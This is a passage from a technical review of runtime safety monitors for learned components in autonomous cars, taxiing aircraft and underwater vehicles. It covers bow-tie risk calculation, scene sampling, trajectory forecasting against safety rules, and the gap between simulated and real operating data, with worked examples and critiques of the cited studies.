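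An OOD detector can therefore guard the estimator by checking whether the current input resembles the estimator's training data. Those data should include the labelled rain and fog, so that familiar bad weather no longer triggers the detector and the estimator can predict how dangerous it is. In the runway experiment, the detector would then accept foggy images, and the estimator would reject only those in which the network was likely to fail.

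The guard adds its own false alarms and misses, and it does not protect against an estimator that is wrong about familiar inputs. When only the guard raises an alarm, the risk is unknown and not necessarily high, so a response like the taxiing aircraft's SLOW command may be more suitable than an emergency stop.

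## Estimating the risk of an accident during operation

A perception error endangers a vehicle only if it leads the vehicle to act unsafely. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) compares two cars that a perception system misses completely. One is in the vehicle's planned path, so the miss will probably cause a collision. The other is outside that path, and the vehicle drives past it.

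The size of an error and the unfamiliarity of an input are both poor indicators of danger. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) simulated a cart that balances a pole. When they changed the gravity or the pole's length and mass, the movements were often very different from those in training, yet the pole stayed up.

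To estimate the danger, a monitor therefore needs information about the vehicle's situation as well as the learned component. It can get this from a hazard model that engineers prepared in advance, a forecast of the vehicle's path, or a comparison of the perceived scene with others that might be the true one.

### Drawing a hazard as a bow tie

A *bow-tie diagram* shows how everyday events could lead to an accident and what could prevent it. The *threats*, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, are on the left. They lead to a *top event* in the middle, which is when the system loses control of the hazard. The *consequences*, such as a collision, are on the right. *Barriers* on the lines left of the top event can prevent it, and those on the right can still prevent an accident after it occurs.

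Safety engineers have long used these diagrams at the design stage. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses them to calculate the risk of an accident while the vehicle operates. Its main example is a simulated car in CARLA with two threats, pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The neural network that drives the car is the prevention barrier for both, since it should slow the car in time. The top event occurs when the car approaches an obstacle too fast. A radar-based automatic emergency brake is the last barrier before a collision.

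Each threat has an expected frequency and each barrier a probability of success. Both can depend on the current state s, which combines known component faults, environmental conditions and the outputs of monitors. If event e₁ leads to event e₂ unless one of the barriers b₁, …, b_n stops it, the rate of e₂ is

R(e₂|s) = R(e₁|s) · ∏ᵢ [1 − P(bᵢ|s)].

Adding up the contributions of all the threats gives the rate of the top event. Multiplying this by the probability that the recovery barrier fails gives the collision rate λ. If collisions occur at random at this rate, the probability of at least one within time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

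Suppose pedestrians appear 0.5 times a minute and vehicles once a minute. The table uses invented success rates for the two barriers.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per minute | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Driving network succeeds | 90% | 60% |
| Top events per minute | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Emergency brake succeeds | 80% | 50% |
| Collisions per minute | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a collision within a minute | 3% | 26% |

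Fog makes the network four times as likely to fail and the brake two and a half times as likely to fail, so the collision rate rises tenfold. A monitor that checked each barrier separately could easily underestimate this increase.

ReSonAte also assigns each event to a severity class, and designers set a maximum acceptable rate for each class. Because the classes are fixed in advance, the calculation does not distinguish a collision at walking pace from one at motorway speed. Hartsell and colleagues list making this distinction as future work.

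### Estimating barrier success from simulated runs

The equations require a success rate for every barrier in every state. To estimate how often the network succeeds against the threat of other vehicles, Hartsell and colleagues simulated 300 scenes in which this threat occurred exactly once and pedestrians never appeared. They counted the barrier as having failed if the car still approached the vehicle too fast.

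For a condition with only a few possible values, such as a blurred camera, they used Laplace's rule of succession. If the condition held in n scenes and the barrier failed in k of them, then

P(b | condition) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2).

With 15 failures in 50 scenes, this gives a success rate of 69%, close to the observed 70%. With no failures in three scenes, it gives 80% rather than an implausible 100%.

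The network's estimated chance of success depended on seven variables. Six were yes-or-no results from blur and blockage detectors on the three cameras. The seventh was the output of an OOD detector that combined a variational autoencoder with a martingale, much like Cai and Koutsoukos's. This output lowered the estimate along a smooth curve fitted to the simulations, rather than triggering an alarm by itself.

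Six yes-or-no variables have 64 combinations, so 300 scenes would supply fewer than five for each. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each variable separately and combined the results. With m variables, and under the independence assumptions they used, the formula is

P(b|s₁, …, s_m) = ∏ⱼ P(b|sⱼ) / P(b)^(m−1).

For example, if a barrier succeeds 80% of the time overall, 60% of the time with a blurred left camera and 50% of the time with a blocked right camera, the formula estimates that it succeeds 37.5% of the time when both faults occur (0.6 × 0.5 / 0.8). This greatly reduces the simulation needed. But two favourable conditions with success rates of 95% each would give an impossible 113%, so the independence assumptions cannot always hold. Developers would be wise to simulate the most important combinations directly.

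### A changing rate against a fixed one

In 2021, Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimated collision rates with the outcomes of 608 simulated runs in varied weather. Some runs had bright images or blurred or blocked cameras. The car collided an average of 0.829 times a minute, or about 50 times an hour, so the experiment tested the calculation on a very unsafe car.

The ReSonAte paper measured the fit with the *log likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed collisions. ReSonAte's changing rate scored −709.8, better than the −740.7 for a fixed rate of 0.829. The difference of 30.9, which the paper calls a "likelihood ratio", is the logarithm of that ratio. The ratio itself is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion.

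That huge number accumulates over 608 runs. For a typical run, the changing rate made the observed outcome only about 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. The runs also used just 46 scenes, so they were not fully independent. The fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated from the test results themselves, but it was still a weak baseline because the weather and faults varied so much between tests. A rate that depended only on the amount of rain would have been a stronger baseline.

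The estimates matched the observed collisions fairly well up to one collision a minute but were too high at higher rates. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, though it would stop the car more often than necessary.

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but it depended on much slower monitors. These monitors, mostly the autoencoder, raised the car's processing time from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds per cycle. At 26.9 metres per second, the braking car would travel almost six metres during a 0.217-second cycle, and its camera would deliver four more images.

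Hartsell and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline. An obstacle closer than 30 metres was the threat, and one closer than five metres was the top event. They estimated the success rates from 350 simulations. In one run, a thruster's efficiency fell to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 15%. Both changes were sensible, but they had not yet checked these estimates against a large number of collisions.

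### Barriers that fail together

ReSonAte multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently in a given state. Rain can make both barriers in the simulated car fail together because it changes the camera images and adds noise to the radar. It can also make a network and its monitor fail together.

Calculating a separate rate for each state solves much of this problem. In the invented example, the network and the brake both do worse in fog, but the fog column already accounts for both effects. The problem returns when the presence of fog is uncertain. Hartsell and colleagues then multiply the average rate of top events by the average failure probability of the recovery barrier. With a 10% chance of fog, this gives 0.195 × 0.23, or 0.045 collisions a minute. The correct average of the collision rates in the two columns is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1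 × 0.3 = 0.057, so their result is 21% too low. They avoided this error in their experiments by supplying the exact weather.

Failures of the two barriers can also be dependent within a broad category such as "fog". Suppose half of the foggy minutes have light fog, in which the network fails 10% of the time and the brake 20%. The other half have dense fog, in which they fail 70% and 80% of the time. The averages are still 40% and 50%, as in the table, but the barriers fail together 29% of the time instead of 20%, and the collision rate is 0.435 a minute instead of 0.3.

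Measuring the brake on the network's actual failures fixes this, as it does for a monitor's miss rate. Most of those failures occur in dense fog, so the brake's measured failure rate would be 72.5%, which gives the right answer of 0.435. Hartsell and colleagues use a similar procedure for recovery barriers, counting how many top events end in a collision. It works as long as those top events come from real failures of the network and not from a staged approach at high speed.

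### Searching for dangerous scenes

Random simulations were enough for a car that crashed 50 times an hour, but a better car would crash so rarely that most simulations would provide little information about its barriers. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore used the results of earlier simulations to choose the next ones.

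Each scene's score was the average collision rate estimated by ReSonAte plus a penalty for running stop signs, running red lights or leaving the route. A scene counted as high-risk if its score exceeded 0.65, the 95th percentile of scores in an earlier calibration set.

One of their two methods, *random neighbourhood search*, tries random scenes until it finds a high-risk one, then explores similar scenes nearby. It moves on once it has found enough neighbours. The other, *guided Bayesian optimisation*, fits a statistical model that predicts the score μ(x) of an untried scene x and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. It then picks the scene with the largest value of

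μ(x) + √β · σ(x).

A large β favours scenes for which the model's predictions are uncertain, while a small β favours scenes that it predicts to be dangerous. Both methods limit how much the weather and the time of day can change from one scene to the next.

Ramakrishna and colleagues generated 250 scenes with each of these methods and with three simpler ones. Halton search, one of the simpler methods, samples evenly across all possible conditions. The last column follows from the other two.

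| Method | High-risk scenes | Total time | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 56% | 309 min | 27 |
| Random search | 66% | 323 min | 31 |
| Halton search | 71% | 315 min | 34 |
| Random neighbourhood search | 83% | 332 min | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 897 min | 15 |

Guided Bayesian optimisation found the highest share of high-risk scenes but the fewest per hour, even though it started with results from the random search. It would make more sense with a slower simulator, where the time spent choosing a scene matters less.

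The threshold was not very demanding. Two-thirds of the randomly chosen scenes exceeded it, compared with only 5% of the calibration scenes, so the new scenes were evidently much harsher overall. Ramakrishna and colleagues also report few infractions even when the estimated risk was high, because the network had been trained well and the emergency brake worked. The search was partly finding scenes that ReSonAte rated as high-risk, not necessarily scenes where its estimates were wrong.

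They also retrained the driving network with 50 of the high-risk scenes, and the number of scenes with infractions fell from 11 to 6 out of 80. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 80 scenes included some in which the original network had already failed. The retrained network still ran red lights.

### Updating the safety case

A safety case, also called an assurance case, usually contains risk estimates made before the system enters service. In a *dynamic assurance case*, data from operation update these estimates. Hartsell and colleagues suggest that if the current risk exceeds its limit, the system should treat the corresponding safety claim as invalid and carry out a contingency plan. In their examples, the car would stop and the underwater vehicle would surface.

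Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work on a longer timescale, revising the risk estimate between missions, possibly with data from a whole fleet. They aim to detect what they call *practical drift*, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance and the absence of accidents hides the rising risk.

In one example, an aircraft uses a neural network to taxi on a wet runway at dusk. In the bow-tie diagram for this example, one threat is that the camera cannot see the centreline, the top event is straying too far from the centreline, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. One barrier switches off the network's position estimates when they become unreliable.

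In 32 hypothetical tests before deployment, this barrier succeeded 24 times and failed 8 times. Denney and Pai represent these results with a *beta distribution*, a probability distribution over the unknown success rate, with a mean of 24/32, or 75%. They set a warning limit of two failures in ten operations. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before switching off the network, and four of the next ten operations count as failures. Adding these results lowers the mean to 30/42, or 71%.

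They also raise the estimated probability of an obscured centreline from 5% to 6.7%. The estimated probability of leaving the runway then rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, which is 1.49 times the original risk but still in the same official risk category. If the operator also allows larger deviations and delays emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000. This is 15 times the original and breaks the safety target, even if no aircraft has left a runway. Tracking barriers can therefore reveal a growing danger long before accident statistics would.

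The example also shows how slowly such an update can react. The 5% estimate for an obscured centreline has the weight of 200 earlier observations, so ten new operations hardly change it. Yet if the estimate were correct, the probability of four or more obscured centrelines in ten operations would be about 1 in 1,000, which suggests that conditions have changed. The old tests of the barrier also describe its behaviour before the operator relaxed it.

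The counting also seems inconsistent. Denney and Pai count the other six operations as successes for the barrier, but assume that the centreline was obscured only four times. If the barrier was not needed in those six operations, they are not evidence that it works, and its estimated success rate should fall to 24/36, or 67%.

### Checking a forecast against a safety rule

A bow-tie model gives an average accident rate for the current conditions. For collisions, that rate can be high in fog whether or not there is a car ahead. Forecasting assesses the particular situation by predicting the vehicle's position over the next few moments and checking whether it will break a safety rule.

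*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for writing such rules about quantities that change over time. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, an engineer could require a car to drive slowly *until* it is far enough from an obstacle. Lin and colleagues' rule requires the distance from the vehicle to every obstacle to *always* exceed a limit c over the next H time steps.

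The *robustness value* ρ measures by how much a path satisfies the rule. If d(t′, i) is the distance to obstacle i at time t′, then

ρ = min d(t′, i) − c,

where the minimum covers all the obstacles and all the times from t to t + H. A positive value means that the vehicle keeps to the rule. If the predicted distances to the nearest obstacle are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35 metres and the limit is 0.3 metres, ρ is 0.05 metres. For an "eventually" rule, the calculation takes the maximum over time instead, since one good moment is enough.

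Lin and colleagues predict the vehicle's next five states (position, speed and heading) from its last five. Since the prediction may be wrong, they subtract a safety margin C from ρ and raise an alarm if the result is negative. With a margin of 0.12 metres, the path in the example would trigger an alarm.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin and needs the true outcome after each prediction. The method assumes that the monitor has error-free information about the vehicle's state, the map and all the obstacles, so it can compare each prediction with what happened five steps later.

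A wide margin causes false alarms, so the monitor also improves its predictor. It saves recordings on which its prediction was poor, sorts them into clusters and trains an additional predictor for each new cluster. It keeps the original predictor, which may still be the best for ordinary conditions. During operation, it uses the predictor whose training data best match the recent movements.

### Missing lidar rays and extra traffic

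Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles. The first was a small racing car that used 21 lidar rays to drive through corridors 1.5 metres wide, and the researchers removed rays or added noise. The second was a car on a two-lane track. Its network was trained with one other vehicle on the road, and the researchers added as many as four more for the tests.

The table shows the hardest version of each disturbance. "Margin" means the adaptive margin, and the last column gives the average warning time, which could be at most five steps.

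| Disturbance | Monitor | Violations caught | Correct alarms | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rays missing | Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Five rays missing | With margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five rays missing | With margin and new predictors | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noisy lidar | Prediction only | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| Noisy lidar | With margin | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| Noisy lidar | With margin and new predictors | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
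| Five other vehicles | Prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Five other vehicles | With margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | With margin and new predictors | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full monitor caught at least 94% of violations in all three cases, usually with almost the maximum warning time. An earlier method that allows for only a limited change in conditions caught 45% to 77%. The changes in these tests far exceeded its limit.

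However, the new predictors were trained on recordings from the disturbed conditions, so their results apply to a vehicle that has already driven with five rays missing. On its first such drive, the vehicle would have only the original predictor and the margin, which caught 56% of violations.

That 56% also shows the weakness of the guarantee. Lin and colleagues set the margin to cover the prediction error in 90% of time steps over the long run. The vehicle is in no danger in most steps, so the guarantee can hold even if the errors are concentrated in the moments before a crash. They also prove that, with their settings, if the monitor never raises an alarm during a drive, the vehicle satisfies the rule with an average probability of at least 0.9 − 21/T over T time steps. For 200 steps, this lower limit is only 79.5%, far too low to certify a car.

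### Forecasting the distance from the limit

Sharifi and colleagues forecast a safety measure without first predicting a path. For a taxiing aircraft, the measure is its distance from the centreline minus the permitted five metres, so a value of zero or more is a violation. The forecaster uses recent values of this measure, recent outputs of the learned component, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. It does not need access to the component's training data or internal values.

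The forecaster predicts a range of possible values and their probabilities. A designer can set an alarm to trigger when the median forecast reaches zero or, more cautiously, when a high quantile does. If the 99.5% quantile is below zero at some future moment, the predicted chance of a violation at that moment is below 0.5%.

Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 aircraft taxi runs in X-Plane, using a small open-source network related to Boeing's TaxiNet. They also used 175 short recordings of a simulated lane-keeping car in clear weather, rain, fog and snow. They compared four forecasting models, each predicting three seconds ahead. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted violations best in both cases, but its results depended strongly on the choice of quantile.

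| Safety rule | Quantile | Violations caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 99.5% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 99.5% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane centre | Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
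| Car within 5 m of the lane centre | 99.5% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The nearly perfect results for the centreline are less impressive than they look because, in many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than five metres from the real one and stayed there. The published figures imply about 47 violations per affected run, counted in overlapping three-second windows, and the test part of an average run lasted only about 40 seconds, so the aircraft was probably outside the limit almost the whole time in these runs. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever the aircraft was *already* too far from the centreline would have done very well, but the study does not test one.

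Heading violations were much briefer, so they are a better test of forecasting. When the forecaster caught 93% of them, more than two-thirds of its alarms were false. Sharifi and colleagues trained the forecaster on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the end of the same run. New runs would probably be harder to predict.

The forecast took about two milliseconds on a powerful data-centre processor, and Sharifi and colleagues did not test it on the kind of computer a vehicle would carry. Looking 12 seconds ahead made the violation forecasts less accurate. At full speed, the braking car travels 81 metres in three seconds and needs 60 metres to stop, so a correct warning three seconds before impact would leave the system about 0.8 seconds to react.

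Like the monitor of Lin and colleagues, this one needs a trustworthy measurement of the vehicle's situation. The aircraft can measure its distance from the centreline with GPS, and Sharifi and colleagues suggest that a car could use radar to estimate the time to a collision. If a forecaster used the braking car's faulty distance estimates as its safety measure, it would probably forecast a safe stop.

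### Comparing the perceived scene with plausible alternatives

Antonante and colleagues assume that the perceived scene may be wrong. Suppose the radar detects an object ahead but the camera does not, and the perception system rejects the radar detection. The planner then receives a scene with an empty road. A separate fault detector detects the disagreement and infers which sensor is probably at fault, and a scene generator adds the missing object. The radar may not show whether the object is a car or a pedestrian, so the generator can produce several versions of the scene with different probabilities.

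The planned movement of the vehicle stays the same in every version. A prediction network estimates how the other road users might move, and each possible future gets a cost that rises with danger. The cost could be based on the time to a collision, for example. If A is the cost in the perceived scene, B the cost in a plausible alternative and θ a danger limit, the *relative scenario risk* is

Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ).

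This is the probability that the alternative is dangerous when the perceived scene appears safe. Antonante and colleagues set θ so that a chosen share of the futures in the perceived scene fall below it.

In an example with 1,000 pairs of futures, θ is set so that 950 of the perceived futures fall below it. If the missing object is in the vehicle's path, the alternative future might exceed θ in 380 of those 950 pairs, a relative risk of 40%. If the object is a car parked in a side street, the alternative might exceed θ in only 19 pairs, a relative risk of 2%. Only the first case justifies an emergency manoeuvre, although the perception error is the same in both.

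The two costs are statistically dependent because both versions share most of the scene. Antonante and colleagues model this dependence with a *copula*, a function that describes how two quantities are related separately from how each varies alone. They also calculate bounds that account for the limited number of sampled futures, but not for mistakes by the prediction network or the scene generator.

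The monitor was tested on 100 realistic perception failures built with NuPlan, a driving benchmark. Its F1 score was twice that of the best existing method, which therefore scored at most 0.5. The monitor also predicted collisions early enough for the vehicle to respond. F1 alone does not give the rate of missed collisions, which matters more for safety.

Antonante and colleagues criticise methods that assume other drivers will act as dangerously as possible, because such methods trigger too many emergency manoeuvres. Miao and colleagues' perception correction is similarly conservative, because it acts on the most dangerous state that could have produced the network's output. Relative scenario risk uses probabilities instead, so it can ignore an alternative that is dangerous only if another driver does something very unlikely.

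Relative risk also excludes danger already present in the perceived scene, which the planner is supposed to handle. On a crowded road, the perceived costs are high, so θ is high as well, and failing to detect a car may add little relative risk. A low relative risk therefore means that the perception error makes little difference, even if the vehicle is about to crash for another reason.

The most demanding requirement is that the alternatives include the true scene. Antonante and colleagues assume that at least one part of the perception system is right about the scene. If heavy rain hides an obstacle from both camera and radar, the two sensors do not disagree, and nothing prompts the generator to add the obstacle.

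### Data, speed and assumptions

| | Hazard model (ReSonAte) | Forecast (Lin; Sharifi) | Plausible alternatives (Antonante) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A bow-tie diagram and hundreds of simulated runs | Recorded paths, or runs with measured violations | A fault detector, a scene generator and a traffic prediction network |
| Input during operation | Weather, faults and monitor outputs | Accurate measurements of the vehicle's situation | The perceived scene and evidence of a perception failure |
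| Speed | 0.3 ms, plus about 0.2 s for the monitors | About 2 ms for Sharifi's forecast | Intended for use while driving |
| Result | Collisions per minute | Whether the vehicle will soon break a rule | Extra risk caused by a perception failure |
| Main assumption | Barriers fail independently in a given state | The measurements are correct | The true scene is among the alternatives |

These results do not show which method is most accurate, because each study used different vehicles, hazards and measures of success. The choice of method probably depends more on what else the vehicle can measure. For example, a taxiing aircraft with reliable GPS can use a forecast, and a car with several independent sensors can compare alternative scenes, at least while the sensors disagree.

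The original braking car can measure the gap only with its camera. A hazard model could still use an OOD score to raise the estimated collision rate as the rain gets heavier. The higher estimate would be a good reason to slow down, but it would not indicate whether the stationary vehicle was 100 metres away or 60.

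## When monitors built in simulation meet real operating data

Many of the monitors described so far have used only simulated data. ReSonAte's success rates for barriers come from simulated runs, and Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitors only on synthetic images. Developers rely on simulators because real failures are rare and dangerous to cause on purpose. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on real roads to show, with statistical confidence, that a car's fatality rate matches that of human drivers. A software change can require new evidence. A simulator can repeat a rare hazard as often as needed, and it records the true distance to every obstacle, so labelling takes almost no effort.

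The drawback is the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between simulated and real operating data. A simulator that is easier than real driving hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder or otherwise unrealistic produces failures that never happen on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce this gap in tests of automated driving. Only 61 reported more than one type of result, such as both image similarity and crashes, so most give little idea of whether a visible difference matters for safety.

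### Several gaps at once

Simulated and real data can differ in appearance, sensor noise, physics, the behaviour of other road users and the frequency of each condition. The table shows how each difference is likely to affect a monitor built in simulation.

| What differs | OOD detector | Risk estimator | Accident-risk calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Flags ordinary real images | Reacts to the rendering instead of the danger | Receives misleading scores from its monitors |
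| Sensor noise | Gives more varied scores, so more cross the threshold | Has no training examples of failures that noise causes | Overrates barriers that need clean data |
| Physics | Gives the same score, but the fallback may start too late | Learns from labels that leave out skids | Predicts the wrong path or stopping distance |
| Behaviour of others | May flag harmless but unfamiliar traffic | Learns from crashes that real people would avoid | Uses the wrong rate of threats |
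| Frequency of conditions | Raises alarms more or less often than in tests | Gives the wrong probabilities | Averages over the wrong mix of conditions |

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated rain without changing tyre grip. An image-only detector could pass every test in such rain and still raise its alarm too late on a slippery real road.

Carelessly mixing real and simulated data can make the appearance gap worse. Suppose developers train a risk estimator on real recordings of successful drives and simulated recordings of crashes. The easiest way to tell the two sets apart is to recognise the simulator's rendering. The estimator could then do extremely well on similar test data but give a low risk estimate on every real road, because real images don't have the rendered look it associates with crashes.

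Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested which gaps between simulation and reality matter most. They drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks, and simulated the same car on copies of those tracks. In some tests, the real car moved but received simulated images. In others, it received real images with simulated obstacles added. Differences in sensing changed the driving more than differences in motion did. That result probably depends on the slow indoor setting, since grip and braking matter much more on a wet motorway.

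A simulator can also pause the car while a monitor finishes its calculation, but a real car keeps moving. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) therefore treats delays as a separate gap between simulation and reality, and warns that the best system in simulation may not be the best on a real track.

### When every score shifts

Suppose an OOD detector's scores for ordinary simulated images follow a normal distribution. To get a false-alarm rate of 1%, the designer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If ordinary real images score δ standard deviations higher, the false-alarm rate becomes

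1 − Φ(2.33 − δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of one standard deviation raises the rate to 9%, and a shift of two raises it to 37%. For a camera that delivers 20 images a second, that means about 6,700 or 27,000 false alarms an hour instead of 720. Noisier scores have a similar effect even if the mean stays the same. Doubling their standard deviation raises the rate to 12%.

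A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. Suppose dangerous images score three standard deviations above ordinary ones in simulation, with the same spread, and the detector catches 75% of them. If all scores are one standard deviation lower in real operation, it catches only 37%. The false-alarm rate also falls, to 0.04%, so the monitor would seem to be working unusually well.

Even switching simulators can change the false-alarm rate. The detector in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) compares a robot's recent movements with a sample of its normal ones. Its developers trained it in one simulator, Genesis, set the threshold there for 1% false alarms, and tested it in another, MuJoCo. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 1% on flat ground but reached 7% on rough ground. In the normal-distribution example, a rise to 7% would require a shift of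 about 0.85 standard deviations.

A risk estimator can rank situations correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose every situation has seven times the odds of failure in reality that it had in simulation. The ranking is still correct, so the estimator's AUROC is unchanged, but an output of 1% now corresponds to a real risk of 6.6%, and an output of 10% to 44%. A developer can correct for a constant factor like this in the same way as for a change in failure frequency, but estimating the factor requires data on real failures.

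Rankings from simulation don't always hold either. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), the safest of several simulated driving policies stayed the safest when its perfect view of the road was replaced by an estimate from a single camera, though it then completed only 8 of 30 drives. But Dolgov (2026) reports in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* that in a 2019 contest to locate a satellite in images, the winner on synthetic images came third among the top ten on real ones, with an error score 40 times as high. The fourth-place entry fell to seventh.

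### The same drives in a simulator and on a model car

For *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella built a simulated copy of a one-sixteenth-scale car and its 11-metre track. They tested three types of neural network that steer from camera images. They trained one copy of each on simulated images and another on real ones, and each copy could drive 50 laps in its own environment without leaving the road. They then corrupted the camera images during the drives with 19 effects, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each, which gave 285 matched pairs of drives.

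| Outcome | Simulated car | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the road for good | 152 | 191 |

The failure rates were close, at 69% in simulation and 72% in reality, but outcomes within individual pairs often differed. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of pairs, worse for the real car in 27% and worse for the simulated car in 15%. The simulated car also recovered from its mistakes more often, perhaps because its steering responded without mechanical delay.

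The gap between simulated and real failures depended on the type of corruption. Blur made the simulated car leave the road and not return in 36 of 75 drives, and the real car in 57. With weather effects, the counts were 50 and 49 out of 60. The fog, frost, snow and rain were digital effects added to the images in both environments, so the close match shows that artificial weather disturbs simulated and real driving about equally, but it doesn't show that the effects resemble real weather.

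Deliberate attacks, which used small image changes designed to mislead the network, had the opposite pattern. In 36 pairs of drives, the result was worse in simulation 16 times and never worse in reality. A risk estimator trained on simulated attacks would probably overestimate the danger to this car.

Stocco and colleagues also measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. This uncertainty, which a monitor could use as its score, was higher on the real car in ordinary driving for all three types of network, by amounts ranging from negligible to large. By the usual convention, "large" means at least 0.8 standard deviations, which would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to at least 6% if the scores are normally distributed. Part of the difference may come from training, since the simulated and real cars used separate copies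 of each network.

The simulated uncertainty was still useful for ranking test conditions by their risk of failure on the real car. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 conditions in which the simulated car had succeeded. Of the 42 with above-median uncertainty, 21 led to failure on the real car, compared with 4 of the other 44. They conclude that developers could skip real tests for the low-uncertainty group, which would have saved about half the testing time and missed "just 5%" of the cases in which the car left the road for good. That percentage is misleading because it divides the four missed failures by all 86 conditions. Those four are 16% of the 25 real failures, and in each of them the car left the road for good.

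### Synthetic fog and real fog

Most physics-based methods of adding fog to camera images use Koschmieder's law. If J is a pixel's colour in clear air, A the colour of the fog and d the distance to the object, the new colour is

I = J e^(−βd) + A (1 − e^(−βd)).

β increases with the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. Developers can control visibility precisely by setting β, whereas real recordings usually don't state the visibility. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* gives this as a reason for using synthetic fog in its 2026 tests, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres.

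Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested whether training on images with synthetic fog helps object detectors in real fog. They trained detectors on 270,000 driving images, either clear or with synthetic fog, and tested them on new synthetic fog and on 1,140 real foggy images from Bijelic and colleagues' dataset. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

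| Training images | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.249 | 0.065 |
| Fog of one density | 0.305 | 0.063 |
| Fog of five densities | 0.312 | 0.059 |

Training on synthetic fog improved detection in synthetic fog by up to 25% but made it slightly worse in real fog. All three detectors performed very poorly on the real images, partly because those images came from a different camera and part of the world. A detector trained on only about 800 of the real foggy images reached 0.255 on held-out images from the same dataset.

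Synthetic fog can still be useful for pretraining. When Mohamed and Huang trained on it first and then on the real images, the results were slightly worse than with real images alone under the default settings (0.245 to 0.249), but slightly better with a learning rate ten times higher (0.257 to 0.261). They compared the learning rates on the test images, so the small gain is probably slightly overstated.

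Images that look more realistic are not necessarily better for training. In 440 comparisons, 22 people chose Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog over an older generator's 93% of the time, but detectors trained on the older generator's fog did at least as well in real fog.

The result may also differ between sensors. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a physical simulation of fog in lidar data that did improve detection on real foggy roads.

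These experiments tested object detectors, but monitors can have the same problem. Keser and colleagues' Grounding DINO monitors missed real rain far more often than synthetic rain, so tests on synthetic rain alone would have made them look nearly perfect.

### Error margins that are too narrow

Spacecraft developers depend on simulation even more than carmakers do, because labelled images of a particular satellite in orbit hardly exist. Dolgov trained a network to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from synthetic images and tested it on real photographs of a mock-up. Some photographs had soft light, similar to sunlight reflected from the Earth, and others had harsh, direct light.

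Dolgov used 1,000 further synthetic images to calculate an error margin that should contain the true orientation 90% of the time. The margin was between 26 and 31 degrees in three training runs. It contained the true orientation for about 89% of new synthetic images, but for only 21% to 27% of the photographs in soft light and 9% to 13% of those in harsh light. The margin would have to be about 160 degrees to reach 90% in harsh light, which covers 78% of all possible orientations.

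Miao and colleagues' perception correction would not work with a margin this unreliable, because it depends on the true state lying within its learned set. The averages can also hide even worse results. In harsh light, a similar margin for position contained the true position for 58% of the nearest fifth of targets and 0.1% of the farthest fifth.

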